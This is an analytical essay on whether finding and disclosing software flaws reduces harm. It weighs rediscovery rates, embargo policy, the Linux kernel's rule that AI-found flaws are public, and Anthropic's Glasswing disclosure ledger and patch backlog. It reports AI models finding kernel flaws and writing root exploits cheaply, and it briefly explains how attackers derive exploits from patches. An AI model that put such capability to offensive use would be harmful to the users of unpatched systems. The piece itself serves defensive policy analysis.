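Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* that some flaws will always escape. A program's code never fully specifies what people want from it, so a tool can't always tell a flaw from an intended feature. Many programs also depend on systems whose code other organisations keep private. The argument that not every flaw can be found is persuasive, but each repair would still be worth more if far fewer flaws remained. A fall in Firefox's monthly count to well below its 2026 peak, with the search just as intense, could show that the supply of flaws is shrinking.

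There is no sign that flaws are declining across software as a whole. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed during the year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Better methods of finding flaws would raise the number disclosed whether few or many existed, so this figure can't settle the question either.

### "Penetrate and patch"

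The complaint that repairing flaws is futile is much older than Rescorla's paper. Early security analysts attacked a system, fixed whatever had let them in and started again, a method known as "penetrate and patch". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* cites work from 1978 and 1979 which found that this process usually never ended. Some fixes introduced new flaws, and analysts could not repair some flaws because the system relied on the faulty behaviour.

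Marcus Ranum, who designed security products, became the method's best-known critic. In *The Network Police Blotter*, Ranum (2000) called it "kludging your way into heaven", a kludge being a clumsy repair. His 2005 essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, excerpted by a forum user in *What we wish MS had learned in 2005*, argued that if the method worked, Internet Explorer would have run out of flaws after ten years of people finding two or three a month. He contrasted it with the mail programs Postfix and qmail, which had a history of very few flaws because their designers had divided them into compartments with limited powers. He considered testing pointless because a badly designed system would always have another flaw, while testers would find nothing in a well-designed one.

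Errata Security's *Why the "Penetrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) answers that Internet Explorer and other products kept gaining new code. It claims that if the industry had stopped adding code and spent ten years auditing only the systems of the late 1990s, no flaws would be left in them. The point about new code is a good answer to Ranum. But Rescorla had tracked versions whose code did not change, and his data did not support the claim that ten years of auditing would have removed all their flaws.

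Errata Security makes a better argument, which is that clients can learn more from a test than which flaws to fix. If a tester guesses a password, the client should change its password policy as well as the password. If a tester breaks in through a memory error, the client should add protections against all errors of that kind. Some programmers also refused to believe that certain errors were dangerous until somebody showed them an attack.

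Ranum was right that good design prevents more flaws than testing removes, but his advice is mostly useful to people who are starting from scratch. At least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed since 1998. Mozilla has adopted a safer programming language but can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code. Even a well-designed program needs testing, because a record of few flaws is weak evidence of security if nobody has looked for them.

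### Disclosing a known flaw and searching for new ones

Rescorla's inequality applies to a researcher who already has a flaw, when the cost of finding it is in the past. Someone deciding whether to search has to include that cost as well. If it costs S to find each flaw, a search that ends in disclosure pays only if

p_r(C_priv + C_pub) − C_pub > S

Suppose p_r is 0.4, private exploitation would cost 100 and public exploitation 20. Silence would cost 48 on average, so disclosure saves 28. A search is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 28 per flaw, but once a flaw has been found, reporting it is worthwhile whatever the search cost. AI tools lower the search cost, S, but they also lead to more patches, and the inequality does not include the cost of installing them. According to Hendrix and Faler, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos.

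Searching for flaws can also be worthwhile when disclosing them publicly is not. A maker that tests a product before release can fix its flaws before any customer is exposed to them, so C_pub is close to zero. The same is true when a red team finds a badly configured server on its own organisation's network, because the owner can correct the settings without telling anyone outside. Rescorla allowed that makers of closed software might also quietly include fixes in routine updates, if attackers could not work out what had changed.

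He also allowed that research into new classes of flaw, automatic methods of discovery and defences might well be worth the effort, but he told one critic that he did not think the same of "the 513th buffer overflow". His doubt applies most directly to the search for familiar kinds of flaw in products that others have already installed, which makes up a good deal of independent security research.

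Kurt Seifried argued on Bugtraq that the question hardly mattered, because criminals, paid testers and security companies all had reasons to keep searching for flaws. That is a fair prediction, but the model already includes attackers who search, through p_r. The prediction also doesn't settle whether defenders should spend their next hour looking for another flaw.

Another reader asked Rescorla what to do with the hour instead, and suggested fixing the many badly configured systems. Rescorla's paper had recommended moving some effort into recovering from attacks and installing patches faster. Faster patching would also weaken his case against disclosure. If automatic updates cut the cost of public exploitation from 100 to 5 while private exploitation still cost 20, the p_r needed to justify disclosure would fall from 0.83 to 0.2.

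## Whether attackers would find the same flaw

Rescorla had to infer p_r, the chance that an attacker rediscovers a flaw, from the rate at which people found flaws of any kind. A more direct method is to count how often two parties independently find the same flaw. Three studies tried this before AI tools became common, and their results range from under 1% to almost 22%.

### Measurements before AI tools

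In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. They covered 288 flaws and credited a finder for 182 of them. Where Microsoft credited several finders, Ozment checked their published reports or emailed them to make sure they had not worked together. Two or three parties had independently found 14 of the 182 flaws, or 7.7%.

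This method only counts people who report a flaw while the maker is still working on the patch, because they have little reason to report it afterwards. Microsoft usually released a patch in less than three months, and it may not have credited every later finder. Ozment therefore thought 7.7% was probably too low, and concluded that Rescorla had been wrong to treat rediscovery as negligible. Like Leichter, he expected people who used similar tools, or who had just learned of a new kind of flaw, to find the same flaws.

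In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the records of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four products. They looked for flaws that at least two different parties had reported.

| Product | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
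| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox. It relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's records, but Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates. Herr and colleagues then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. The low figure for OpenSSL may reflect poor records. For example, Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's list credits only Mehta.

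For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the American research institute RAND examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, to see how many of the underlying flaws had become public. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would independently discover a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and below 1% within 90 days. Over the life of the collection, 40% of the flaws became public. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average.

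### Why the rates differ

Herr and Ablon warned in a joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), that the length of time matters a great deal. But it can't explain the whole gap, because a second party had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within one month of the first report, while fewer than 1% of RAND's flaws became public in three months.

The studies also covered different kinds of flaw. The owners of RAND's collection wanted exploits that would keep working, so they had good reason to prefer flaws that other people would miss. Bounty hunters have no such reason and may well report whatever they find first. At Bugcrowd, a firm that runs bounty programmes, the rediscovery rate was 16.9% for the most severe flaws and 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two grades. If less severe flaws are easier to find, this suggests that easier flaws are rediscovered more often.

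The percentage also depends on whose list a study starts from. Suppose attackers know of ten flaws in a program, defenders have reported 100, and five flaws are on both lists. Defenders have found half of the attackers' flaws, but attackers have found only 5% of the defenders'. RAND measured how much of a private stockpile the public had found. Rescorla's inequality uses the opposite figure, the share of defenders' flaws that attackers find. Ozment's study and the one by Herr and colleagues started from defenders' flaws, but could count only second finders who reported the flaw.

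Attackers rarely leave such records, but Herr and colleagues mention one case that offers some evidence. Of five serious flaws in the tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked, other attackers had already been using one before the leak. That is 20%, but the sample is only five flaws, and the thieves may have selected them.

A low yearly rate can still add up over a long period. If 5.7% of flaws become public each year, a given flaw has a 94.3% chance of staying secret for one year. Its chance of becoming public within five years is

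1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵ = 1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25

or about 25%. This assumes that the rate stays constant. Over 14 years the same calculation gives 56%, compared with the 40% that RAND observed, so the rate may fall once the easier flaws have gone. Some of the flaws also joined the collection late and had less time to become public. The calculation would not work for the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*, which covers the time until a patch came out instead of a fixed year.

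### Many people with similar tools

A small team handles private reports of flaws in the *kernel*, the central part of Linux. In early 2024 the team received two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, according to Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer quoted by Tom's Hardware. Most of the reports were sound, but many described the same flaws.

On April 30, a developer on a public security list wrote that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw before its embargo ended. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that Linux kernel developers were seeing this too, within the few days it took to merge a fix. That spring, two researchers reported the same Linux flaw nine hours apart. In May, Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", in a message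 quoted by Slashdot.

Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said roughly 30% of Linux security bug reports are duplicates, according to The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* (2026). This is a share of reports, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier rates, which are shares of flaws. If 30 of 100 reports are duplicates, the reports describe 70 different flaws. If no flaw was reported more than twice, 30 of the 70 had a second finder, or 43%. If every flaw with duplicates was reported four times, only ten of the 70 had more than one finder, or 14%. The 14% figure is close to the rates from before AI, although the kernel's duplicates arrive within days instead of weeks or months.

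Attackers can run similar searches without telling anyone, and the cost has fallen sharply. In November 2026, OpenAI described a search of the kernel in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Its models found 1,724 flaws and, for 948 of them, wrote working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). Each exploit cost about $1,279, while hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for one. The models first narrowed the search to the most promising 7% of the kernel's code. If other people's models choose much the same 7%, they will find flaws in an order far from the random one that Rescorla assumed.

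*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws the model found were being publicly discussed. This suggests that other people had found many of them too, although some of the discussion may have begun with OpenAI's own reports.

OpenAI used a specialised model, but companies outside the United States also have capable models. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in open-source projects, including Linux. Restricting access to the strongest American models may delay attackers, but it won't stop them from searching for flaws.

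### Linux drops the embargo

In May 2026 the Linux kernel's developers began telling people to treat any flaw they found with AI as public. Tarreau (2026) wrote the rule into the project's reporting guide, *Security bugs*, and attributed it to Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman. The guide says such flaws "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Torvalds added that private reporting makes the duplication worse because finders can't see each other's reports.

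In November, Torvalds merged a revised guide for Linux 7.4. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, describes how it divides the information about an AI-found flaw:

- **Public:** the finder posts the fix and a description of the flaw to the usual mailing lists.
- **Private:** the finder sends the maintainers the full report and a *reproducer*, the code or steps that trigger the flaw, with a pointer to the public fix.

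The message with the fix must not explain how to exploit the flaw. If the flaw could affect security, finders must also keep the reproducer off the public lists, whether or not they used AI. The earlier version of the guide called for the report itself to be public.

The guide argues that secrecy about these flaws "would protect nobody", because others have probably found them already, and that an embargo would only delay the fix. Public fixes also get better testing. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) explains that automated systems test and review patches on the public lists. A private patch misses those checks and ends up on the lists anyway.

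Flaws that people find without AI can still be embargoed if they are easy to exploit on a properly configured system and are an imminent threat to many users. The usual limit is seven days. Under the mid-2026 text, the period began only when a sound fix was ready, and the developers could extend it to 14 days in exceptional cases.

The case for the new rule depends on how often different people find the same flaw. The guide says this happens "systematically", but it bases that on the security team's experience and gives no count, and Robinson's estimate allows for many flaws with only one known finder. When a flaw has only one known finder, a public fix shows attackers where to look before users have installed it, and an attacker with a good AI model may be able to write the missing exploit. But the kernel's embargoes were already so short that users lose little protection, and they may get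 a better patch sooner.

One weakness of the rule is that it treats all AI-found flaws alike. Thousands of people may be able to find a flaw with a cheap public model on the same afternoon, while a flaw that only an unreleased model can find might stay hidden for months.

### Two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's public list of the flaws its models have found seems to contradict the kernel developers. By September 2026, the company said it had 26,153 findings, with 2,736 on the list. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only two of the listed findings marked as duplicates, or 0.07%, compared with Robinson's figure of 30% for Linux reports.

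The two records measure different things. Maintainers see every report sent to them, so they can tell when two people have found the same flaw. Anthropic can tell only if it checks first or a maintainer replies that the flaw is already known. Of the listed findings, 2,096 had gone to maintainers without a confirmed fix and another 191 had apparently not been sent, so most had no final outcome. If someone else later reports one of these flaws, the maintainer will see the duplicate, but Anthropic's list may not show it.

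Reviewers can also remove duplicates before anyone counts them. In a similar programme run by OpenAI, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits do this before sending findings to maintainers. The number of duplicates a finder lists may therefore reflect how well it checked its reports rather than how often others found the same flaws.

Anthropic's list contains more evidence of rediscovery, since developers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If all 18 are among the 202 findings marked as fixed, that is about 9%, close to Ozment's figure. Some of those repairs may have been accidental, since a programmer can remove a flaw while rewriting code for another reason. Garrity expects the number to rise because no one has yet reviewed and reported most of Anthropic's findings.

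The low count may also be partly accurate, because Anthropic restricted access to its bug-finding model and few outsiders could run the same search. Many of the people reporting Linux flaws, by contrast, were using widely available tools. The kernel's records are therefore better evidence of what happens once a tool is common, but they come from one very popular project, and a little-used program may attract only one searcher. Neither record includes flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

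### If rediscovery is nearly certain

Rescorla's condition for disclosure, p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, can be rearranged to show how costly private exploitation has to be compared with public exploitation:

C_priv / C_pub > (1 − p_r) / p_r

If p_r is 0.25, as in the five-year calculation, disclosure reduces expected harm only if private exploitation would do more than three times as much harm as public exploitation. At 0.9, the threshold falls to a ninth as much. As p_r approaches 1, the condition becomes C_priv > 0, so disclosure is better if attackers would do any harm before the flaw became public, because keeping quiet would no longer prevent public exploitation and would only let private exploitation happen first.

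This is a strong argument against keeping a flaw secret indefinitely, but a weaker one against a short embargo. The condition compares telling the maker with never telling anyone, so it leaves out the value of delay. A few weeks of secrecy can help if defenders use them to prepare a patch and attackers are likely to need longer to find the flaw. The kernel's rule makes sense because its developers expect someone else to find the same flaw within days. The cryptographic weaknesses that two companies found separately will take years to repair, so even a much slower rate of rediscovery could matter.

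### What one more searcher adds

When flaws are often rediscovered, it is more important to report a flaw but less useful to go looking for one, because another defender may soon report it anyway. The search then gains only the time between the two reports, as it did for the researcher whose report came nine hours before someone else's.

The benefit of adding another searcher shrinks quickly as more people search. Suppose each searcher working alone would take 20 weeks on average to find a particular flaw, with the same chance of success each week. If *n* people search independently, the average wait until one of them finds it is 20/*n* weeks. A second searcher cuts the wait from 20 weeks to 10, while a tenth cuts it from about 2.2 weeks to 2, or by about a day and a half. If attackers were already using the flaw and doing 1 unit of harm a week, the second searcher would prevent 10 units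 of harm on average and the tenth about 0.2, ignoring harm after disclosure. The tenth adds even less if everyone runs the same model with similar instructions, because their searches are then not independent.

An extra report also takes time to handle. Torvalds described maintainers spending their days forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the flaw weeks ago. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain Linux's networking code, estimated that AI had prompted between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch, most of them low-priority fixes or clean-ups. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). A tenth report that saves users a day and a half but takes a maintainer an afternoon to handle may do more harm than good.

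Searchers can contribute more by looking where others don't. The Linux kernel's guide says AI can find flaws efficiently in rarely explored code, but warns that some old code has almost no users left to protect. Torvalds suggested that searchers could also help by writing a patch along with their report.

Defenders as a group still could not safely stop searching. The tenth searcher adds little because nine others are already searching. If all ten stopped because they assumed someone else would find the flaw, only attackers would still be looking for it.

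## Whether the repair arrives in time

Finding a flaw before attackers do gives defenders some time, but the software is no safer until someone fixes it. The maker has to write a patch and system owners have to install it, and attackers may learn of the flaw in the meantime.

### Publication and the speed of patches

Schneier argued that makers hurried only when researchers published, but he gave no figures. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006). They combined records from CERT/CC, which gave makers time before it published, with records from SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq. Disclosure made makers 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Makers patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source projects were quicker than makers of closed software.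 Makers responded faster when CERT/CC had handled the flaw, perhaps because it had better contacts with them and its analysis was useful. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, appeared in 2010.

This is good support for Schneier's claim about makers, although finders chose which flaws to publish at once, and those flaws may have differed from the rest in unrecorded ways. It doesn't show that users were better off, because attackers could do more harm during the shorter wait for a repair than during the longer one.

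### Attacks before and after disclosure

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) measured what attackers did before and after flaws were disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras worked at the security firm Symantec, which had records of the program files that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers since February 2008, including files not known to be harmful at the time. They took malicious files that Symantec had since linked to particular flaws and looked up when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, it was part of a zero-day attack.

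"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before their public disclosure between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously identified 11 of them as zero-days. The secret use lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days. Rescorla had relied on an estimate of about one month. The real periods may have been longer, since the records didn't go back far enough to show when some attacks began.

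For 15 of the 18 flaws, attackers targeted fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Of the exploited flaws that were not zero-days, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

Rescorla was therefore wrong about how long private exploitation lasts but probably right that it usually affects far fewer machines than public exploitation. But counting machines can understate the harm, because one industrial control system may matter more than thousands of home computers. One of the 18 flaws was among those used by Stuxnet, a worm built to attack such systems.

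The increase in attacks also does not measure how many succeeded. For the period before disclosure, Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files, and for the period after it, detections by Symantec's antivirus software, which could by then recognise them. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported in the same years, including flaws that attackers exploited through documents or websites.

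Schneier's window of exposure lets us combine the two studies. Suppose attackers already have a flaw, and the vendor would take 60 days to patch it after a private report but 31 days after publication. Publication roughly halves the exposure, so it reduces total harm only if daily harm less than doubles. The smallest increase in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found was a doubling. The comparison is rough because many of the attacks they counted came after a patch was available, but it suggests that getting a patch 29 days sooner often doesn't justify publishing before the patch.

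### How a patch reveals the flaw

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, so withholding the details until the patch is released doesn't keep the flaw secret for much longer. An attacker compares the program before and after the patch to see what changed. Suppose the new version rejects file names of more than 255 characters and the old version accepted them. The attacker can guess that a longer name makes the old version misbehave, try several on an unpatched copy, and study the failures until one turns out to be useful. Changes to open-source software are public, often with the programmer's explanation beside them, but with closed software the attacker has to compare machine code, which is slower. Bilge and Dumitras cite work from 2008 showing that software could build exploits from patches automatically.

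The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). He says embargoes therefore protect users less and projects need to release repairs faster.

Of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's 2025 count, attackers had used almost 29% by the day each was disclosed, so even an owner who patched that day could have been too late.

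Attackers moved quickly in two cases in October 2026. Mass attempts to exploit the PHP flaws began shortly after the patches came out on October 21. Node2Shell, a flaw in the Brotli compression library, appeared the same week. It affected Node.js, which many websites use to run JavaScript on their servers. The JavaScript maintainer Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, described people rushing to patch it on October 25. Zorz (2026) reported in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* that attackers were using it by October 27. Both cases were unusually well known, so attackers probably take longer to exploit most patched flaws.

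### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing is the largest public test so far of whether repairs can keep up when flaws are found much faster. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, including most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

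Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the makers of important software to find and fix its flaws first. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model might be able to power cyberattacks.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

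In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its models with fewer safeguards blocking their work. Glasswing members moved into the level called Specialized Access.

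Choosing partners this way made sense if the aim was to protect the most people quickly, but it favoured large organisations that could already afford security teams. Much of the software these organisations depend on comes from small open-source projects, and Anthropic itself searched many of those projects for flaws.

### From candidate to patch

When a Claude model finds a possible flaw in open-source code, Anthropic adds it to a list of candidates. Most candidates that go further take one of two routes. In the first, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic or the firm also checks whether a fix already exists. In the second, Anthropic sends the finding to the maintainers without that independent check, in some cases because they asked for every finding.

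Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a *hash*, a fingerprint computed from the details of the finding. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company hasn't changed them.

Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The company's dashboard that day showed 1,596 flaws reported across 281 projects and 97 flaws patched, as quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures in the table come from a later version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

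| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates in open-source code | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates assessed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Assessed candidates judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reported findings known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic knew of patches for 6% of its reported findings in May and 12% in November. In May, it said the figure was low because many software makers were still within the usual 90-day window, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who repair software were already overloaded.

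The first reason no longer applies to the flaws reported by May, since their 90 days ended by August. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 findings, only 39% would have been patched after more than five months. The real share could be somewhat higher, because some reports were duplicates and Anthropic may still not know about some quiet repairs. But many of the later patches must have been for later reports, which would lower the share.

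The May update also says that makers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. They had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by then, so the average presumably covers the quickest repairs and excludes the flaws still unpatched.

A flaw can also remain dangerous long after Anthropic counts it as patched, because Anthropic does so once the project has released a repair, whether or not anyone has installed it.

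### Counting the same ledger differently

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker count. The firm, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in September. Over roughly the same period, the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. One likely reason for the gap is that the ledger omits many details until a finding's disclosure period ends, so it may still list a repaired flaw as disclosed. Anthropic could settle the matter by explaining why the two totals differ.

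VulnCheck also cites the rise in entries marked as duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic was holding them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same as another of the company's own, so these counts do not measure how often outsiders found the same flaw.

The duplicates did make extra work for maintainers. In October Anthropic said it had sent them nearly 5,000 unverified reports in bulk, but by November its dashboard listed only 3,225 findings sent directly. Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the total, so maintainers had apparently received well over a thousand reports that were repeats or mistakes.

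Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the repair does not appear in the ledger. According to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by May, and Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws of all severities. Most partners have published no comparable count of repairs, so the ledger probably understates what the project has achieved, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

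### Why a candidate is not a confirmed flaw

The success rate of the assessed findings may not hold for all 23,019 candidates, so the list may not contain the roughly 20,900 real flaws that this rate would imply. Anthropic defines a candidate as every distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced "before any triage", meaning before anyone has sorted the real flaws from the mistakes. Reviewers also didn't assess a random sample. In May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the candidates as high-severity or critical, and all 1,752 that reviewers assessed came from that group. Their success rate is weak evidence about the 16,817 candidates that the model rated less serious.

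Anthropic also defines "valid" loosely. It counts flaws that somebody had already reported, and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, attackers can't normally reach the code. Reviewers agreed that 1,587 of the 1,752 findings were real but confirmed only 1,094 as high-severity or critical. Maintainers seem to be stricter still. Garrity found that, among ledger entries that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

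Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how far the rates can differ. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by November he had examined 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity vulnerabilities. He had not yet decided on the other nine, so at most 15 of the 34, or 44%, will prove to be vulnerabilities. Curl's code has had more scrutiny than most, so the share of reports that prove real may well be higher for other projects.

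In November, outside firms had not reviewed 31,590 of the candidates. At the firms' rate of 94.2%, these candidates would include almost 30,000 real flaws, and at curl's rate about 14,000. Both estimates ignore duplicates, which made up more than a fifth of the ledger. The backlog surely contains thousands of real flaws, but nobody knows the exact number.

Some confirmed flaws have not reached the people who could fix them. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. The remaining 4,147 include known flaws and flaws that nobody plans to fix, and Anthropic may have sent some of them directly. But the company acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. These are more worrying than the unchecked candidates, because Anthropic knows they are real and the maintainers don't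 know they exist.

### The people who do the repairs

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company tries to agree on a pace that each project can sustain and to include a suggested patch where it can. But in January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its usual deadline from 90 days to 30 or 45. The policy also says that a person has generally reviewed each report, but the outside firms had not checked 63% of the findings reported by November.

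In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. By then Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings, and it said that its "human capacity to validate these findings" was the bottleneck. Willing maintainers now get findings sooner, but they also take on the validation work that Anthropic could not keep up with.

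The Linux kernel shows how much the workload has grown. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 catalogued flaws each. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), the number then rose to around 1,000 in version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2, and AI tools found most of the recent ones. Most were low-priority or in obsolete code. The kernel's developers give a catalogue number to almost any bug that could affect a running system. This inflates the totals but can't explain the rise, because they adopted the practice before version 6.9.

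Earlier in 2026 they also deleted a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an outdated kind of telephone line. Together these had dozens of known flaws. Deleting code that few people use is often better than patching it, because nobody has to maintain it afterwards.

Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu version of Linux, responded by moving to a two-week cycle for kernel updates. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that the company aims to offer users a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure while it prepares a patch. Faster releases shorten the time in which attackers can study a public fix before users receive it, but they don't help users who don't install them. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, whose finding Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

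The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its security work to rest from September 17 to October 6, after curl had taken a similar break in the summer. Gascón, who took part, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of the sorting and patching in the JavaScript world. The team watched for emergencies, but there were none. It published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total so far, despite closing for almost half the month.

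Companies with paid staff can move much faster. Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, businesses used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 by then. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, without having to go through a volunteer. AI can evidently help people write patches quickly, but someone who understands the program still has to decide whether to accept them.

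### A backlog or a head start

Anthropic itself wrote in May that a period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly "presents new risks". A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief, as the NSA's stolen tools were. Attackers can also use each patch as a clue to the flaw it fixes, then target owners who haven't installed it. And a maintainer who spends a week on 30 doubtful reports has a week less to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

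VulnCheck also asked in June how many flaws in the backlog attackers would find and use before Anthropic got to them. The search would have failed to prevent those attacks, but it wouldn't have caused them, since attackers who find a flaw themselves don't need Anthropic's list. Such an attack would still be a serious failure if Anthropic had known about the flaw for months and told nobody who could fix it.

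There is little sign of such harm so far. VulnCheck counted 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic by November 9 and knew of attacks on only two. One of them, in the publishing software Ghost, let strangers read a site's database. VulnCheck treats the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It is also evidence that publishing these flaws has done users very little harm, though attacks can take months to come to light.

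Defenders of the project can reply that the flaws were there anyway and that attackers will soon have the same tools. Progress has been fast. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 more by April. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 had already helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws by September.

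That is a strong reason to start searching early, but the head start helps only with flaws that somebody repairs before it ends. Between May 22 and November 2, the number of patches Anthropic knew of rose by 532, or a little over three a day. At that pace, repairing the other 4,458 reported findings would take nearly four years. Even if half needed no repair, the rest would take almost two years. Neither estimate includes findings that Anthropic has not yet reported.

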